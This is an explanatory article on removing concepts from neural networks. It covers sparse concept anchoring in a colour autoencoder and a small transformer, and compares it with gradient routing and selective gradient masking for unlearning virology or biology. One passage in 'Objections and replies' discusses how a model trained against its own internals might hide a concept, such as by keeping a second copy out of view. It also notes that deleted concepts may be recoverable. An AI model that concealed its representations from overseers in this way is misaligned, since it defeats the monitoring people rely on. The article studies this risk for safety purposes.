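Fraser and Wielopolski call the R² between error and similarity, 99% here, the intervention's selectivity. This is very different from the ratio of intended to off-target effects. An intervention that ruined pure red and left orange untouched would be more precise in the ordinary sense, but its R² would be lower because the formula predicts that orange will get worse.

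This measure is deliberate. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* counts removing red as a success when it affects orange "by an appropriate amount". On this view, the target is redness in general, including the redness in orange, and a good intervention removes it from each colour in proportion to how much that colour contains.

The results would look much worse if the target were only pure red. Suppression raises the error on orange by more than half as much as on red, and the errors on orange, pink, yellow and magenta add up to more than the error on red. The paper's main results table omits these four colours, though its charts of error by hue include them.

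A developer who wants to remove deception from a model might welcome graded damage to manipulation, but not to the model's ability to write a novel with a dishonest narrator. Deception has no agreed scale for checking what damage is "appropriate", as colours do.

### Why zeroing red also damaged cyan

In the network with only attractive terms, cyan lay opposite red, at about (−1, 0, 0, 0). Setting the first dimension to zero removes both positive and negative values, so it erased cyan as thoroughly as red. Ordinary projection would have done the same. Suppression left cyan intact because Fraser and Wielopolski restricted it to activations within 90 degrees of red, so that result does not show whether the geometry had separated the two colours.

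Ablation also affects red itself differently, because it happens before the network normalises z. Suppose that red is (5, 0.3, 0.4, 0) before normalisation. Zeroing the first number leaves (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0), and dividing by the length gives (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). A faint trace has become a full-length vector, and the decoder turns it into some other colour. If that colour were random, with each channel uniform between 0 and 1, the expected error for red would be

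⅓[E(1 − r)² + E(g²) + E(b²)] = ⅓[⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓] = ⅓

The measured errors of 0.333 and 0.343 are close to this, but they don't show that the replacement is random. A given network always turns red into the same colour, and if that colour were black, the error would also be exactly ⅓.

To spare cyan, the network must keep colours other than red out of the dimension that will be ablated. *Experiment 2.8* tried to do this by repelling colours from the direction opposite red. According to its successor, *Experiment 2.9*, the repulsion cleared that direction, but ablation then removed far more than red, perhaps because such a small network couldn't satisfy so many constraints. The final version had five dimensions instead of four, and two hidden layers of 10 units in the encoder and decoder. Early in training, it repelled every colour, including red, from the first dimension. The anchor later pulled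 red back in.

With these changes, ablation still removed red but left cyan intact. It damaged orange and pink about as much as before. Reserving a dimension therefore protected red's opposite but not its neighbours, because they also use the red dimension.

In an additional experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski removed a whole family of concepts at once. They confined vivid colours to two dimensions without anchoring red, then ablated both dimensions. The error rose by 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan, 0.19 for purple and 0.16 for lime, but did not measurably rise for black, grey and white. Removing a whole family may be a more promising use of the method than removing a single member, since no neighbours within the family have to be spared.

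### Choosing the best of sixty networks

The results above come from the best networks. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks that differed only in their random seed. They discarded any network that another beat on every criterion, then picked the one with the highest selectivity. Suppression was reliable, with an average R² of 0.95 and a minimum of 0.88. Ablation after repulsion was less reliable, with an average R² of 0.86, a standard deviation of 0.15 and, according to the notebook, a minimum of 0.06.

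A developer can't train a large language model 60 times and keep the best one. Fraser later reported that the variation between runs disappears if the developer specifies what the deleted concept should turn into, instead of leaving this to the normalisation. That would be an important improvement, because it would remove the least controlled step of ablation.

It's also unclear how permanent the removal is. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that the clean layout might help someone recover a deleted concept, since inputs that relied on it may now produce unusually short vectors before normalisation. They didn't test how quickly retraining would restore the concept of red.

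### Objections and replies

One common objection is that not all concepts correspond to a single direction. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that a subspace can hold a concept with a more complicated shape, and the experiment on the circle of hues supports this. The paper also suggests that if the shape is unknown, a developer could reserve more dimensions than the concept is likely to need, but it describes this idea as speculative.

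Another worry is that using a model's internals as a training signal teaches it to hide what it represents. The paper argues that anchoring only influences where the network represents red and gives it no reason to avoid doing so. This seems right for the anchor term, but the network could still keep a second copy elsewhere, and the danger of missing such copies was the main argument against searching for a concept after training. In the autoencoder, the decoder receives only four or five numbers for each colour, so a second copy would be detectable because the autoencoder would still reproduce red after the ablation, but a transformer has many more places to store one.

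The authors report that training took longer than such a simple network should need, and that the version with repulsion required ten hand-chosen pairs, each a training step and a weight. They expect the overhead to be modest in larger models, where anchored concepts would be a smaller part of the whole, but they have not measured this.

*SCA2*, the public code repository for the follow-up project, describes anchoring as the only method of its kind whose side effects one can bound from geometry before intervening. Geometry does determine exactly how a projection changes an activation, but not what later layers do with the result. The colour prediction worked because the tiny decoder was close to linear and training had aligned the activations with colour similarity. Both conditions need to be checked in each new network, and the word "bound" suggests a guarantee that the experiments don't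 provide.

### Gradient routing

Fraser and Wielopolski overlooked the closest existing method in their paper and acknowledged this afterwards. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. It reserves part of a network by controlling which weights each example can change, and in simplified form the update to the weights is

Δw = −η m(x) ⊙ g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient for example x, which indicates how to adjust each weight. The step size is η, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m(x) is 1 for weights that the example may change and 0 for the others. If texts about viruses can change only a reserved block of weights, a developer can later delete that block and hope that this removes most of the model's knowledge about viruses.

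Cloud and colleagues went beyond toy data from the start. In one language model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and other related words also became aligned with that dimension. In a larger model, they routed a short list of virology-related words, and deleting the reserved part made the model worse at virology text in general. They call this spread to related text absorption. Once the reserved part is active on related text, it already helps the model predict it, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

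Absorption makes up for missing labels, much as red's neighbours gathered around its anchor. The risk is also the same, because the part to be deleted may absorb related knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

In 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM) and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. When some of the training data was mislabeled, SGTM gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the data did. The removal was also harder to undo, since retraining the model to its former level on biology took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

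The evidence for working on real text and removing concepts permanently is much stronger for gradient routing than for anchoring. But anchoring gives a developer a known direction in activation space, which lets them suppress a concept reversibly and predict which related concepts will be impaired. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same task.

### Anchoring in a transformer

Fraser has since anchored red in a small transformer, but hasn't yet reported removing it. The work began in July 2026, according to the progress reports on *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a page on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects. The model has four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it learns equations such as "red + blue = purple". Similar models without an anchor were almost perfect on equations they had never seen when the vocabulary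 had 216 colours.

The labels were realistic in that they indicated that an equation contained something red, but not which word it was. In the first of six experiments with anchoring, red moved to the right place, but all the other colours moved with it. Fraser mostly fixed this by restoring the term that keeps other examples out of the reserved dimension, and by making the anchor pull mainly on whichever word in the equation was already closest to it. In practice this was the red word, whether it came first or second.

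After that, less red colours were less aligned with the anchor, and colours that weren't red at all were nearly perpendicular to it. The model still mixed colours accurately. Fraser could also remove the schedule for the anchor's weight and halve the training time, but had to keep the schedule for the repulsive term, because a constant weight with the same total effect lost the gradation between colours.

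These results show that anchoring can position a concept in a transformer without harming the model's main task, but not that removing the concept would work. Later layers might recover red from another word through attention, or from parts of the residual stream that the anchor doesn't cover.

Changing the architecture can rule out such detours. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, inserts a layer of concepts just before the output of its language models. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that this layer converts the model's final activation into strengths for a set of concepts, then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors. Only the rebuilt activation reaches the output. *Scaling inherently interpretable language models* reports that the resulting model, Steerling-8B, remains competitive with open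 models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the vectors for two concepts can still overlap, so ruling out detours isn't enough to separate neighbouring concepts.

Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus and used to employ Fraser, recommended the project to a donor but worries that it may move to small language models too late and then to large ones too soon. Fraser prefers to stay with colours for now because a failure there would be easier to interpret. The next step is to anchor an operation, such as addition, and try to remove it. After that, Fraser plans to have the model both complete equations and judge whether finished ones are true, and to test whether suppression can remove the first ability without harming the second. This is a harder test of precision than sparing cyan because the two abilities depend on much of the same knowledge.
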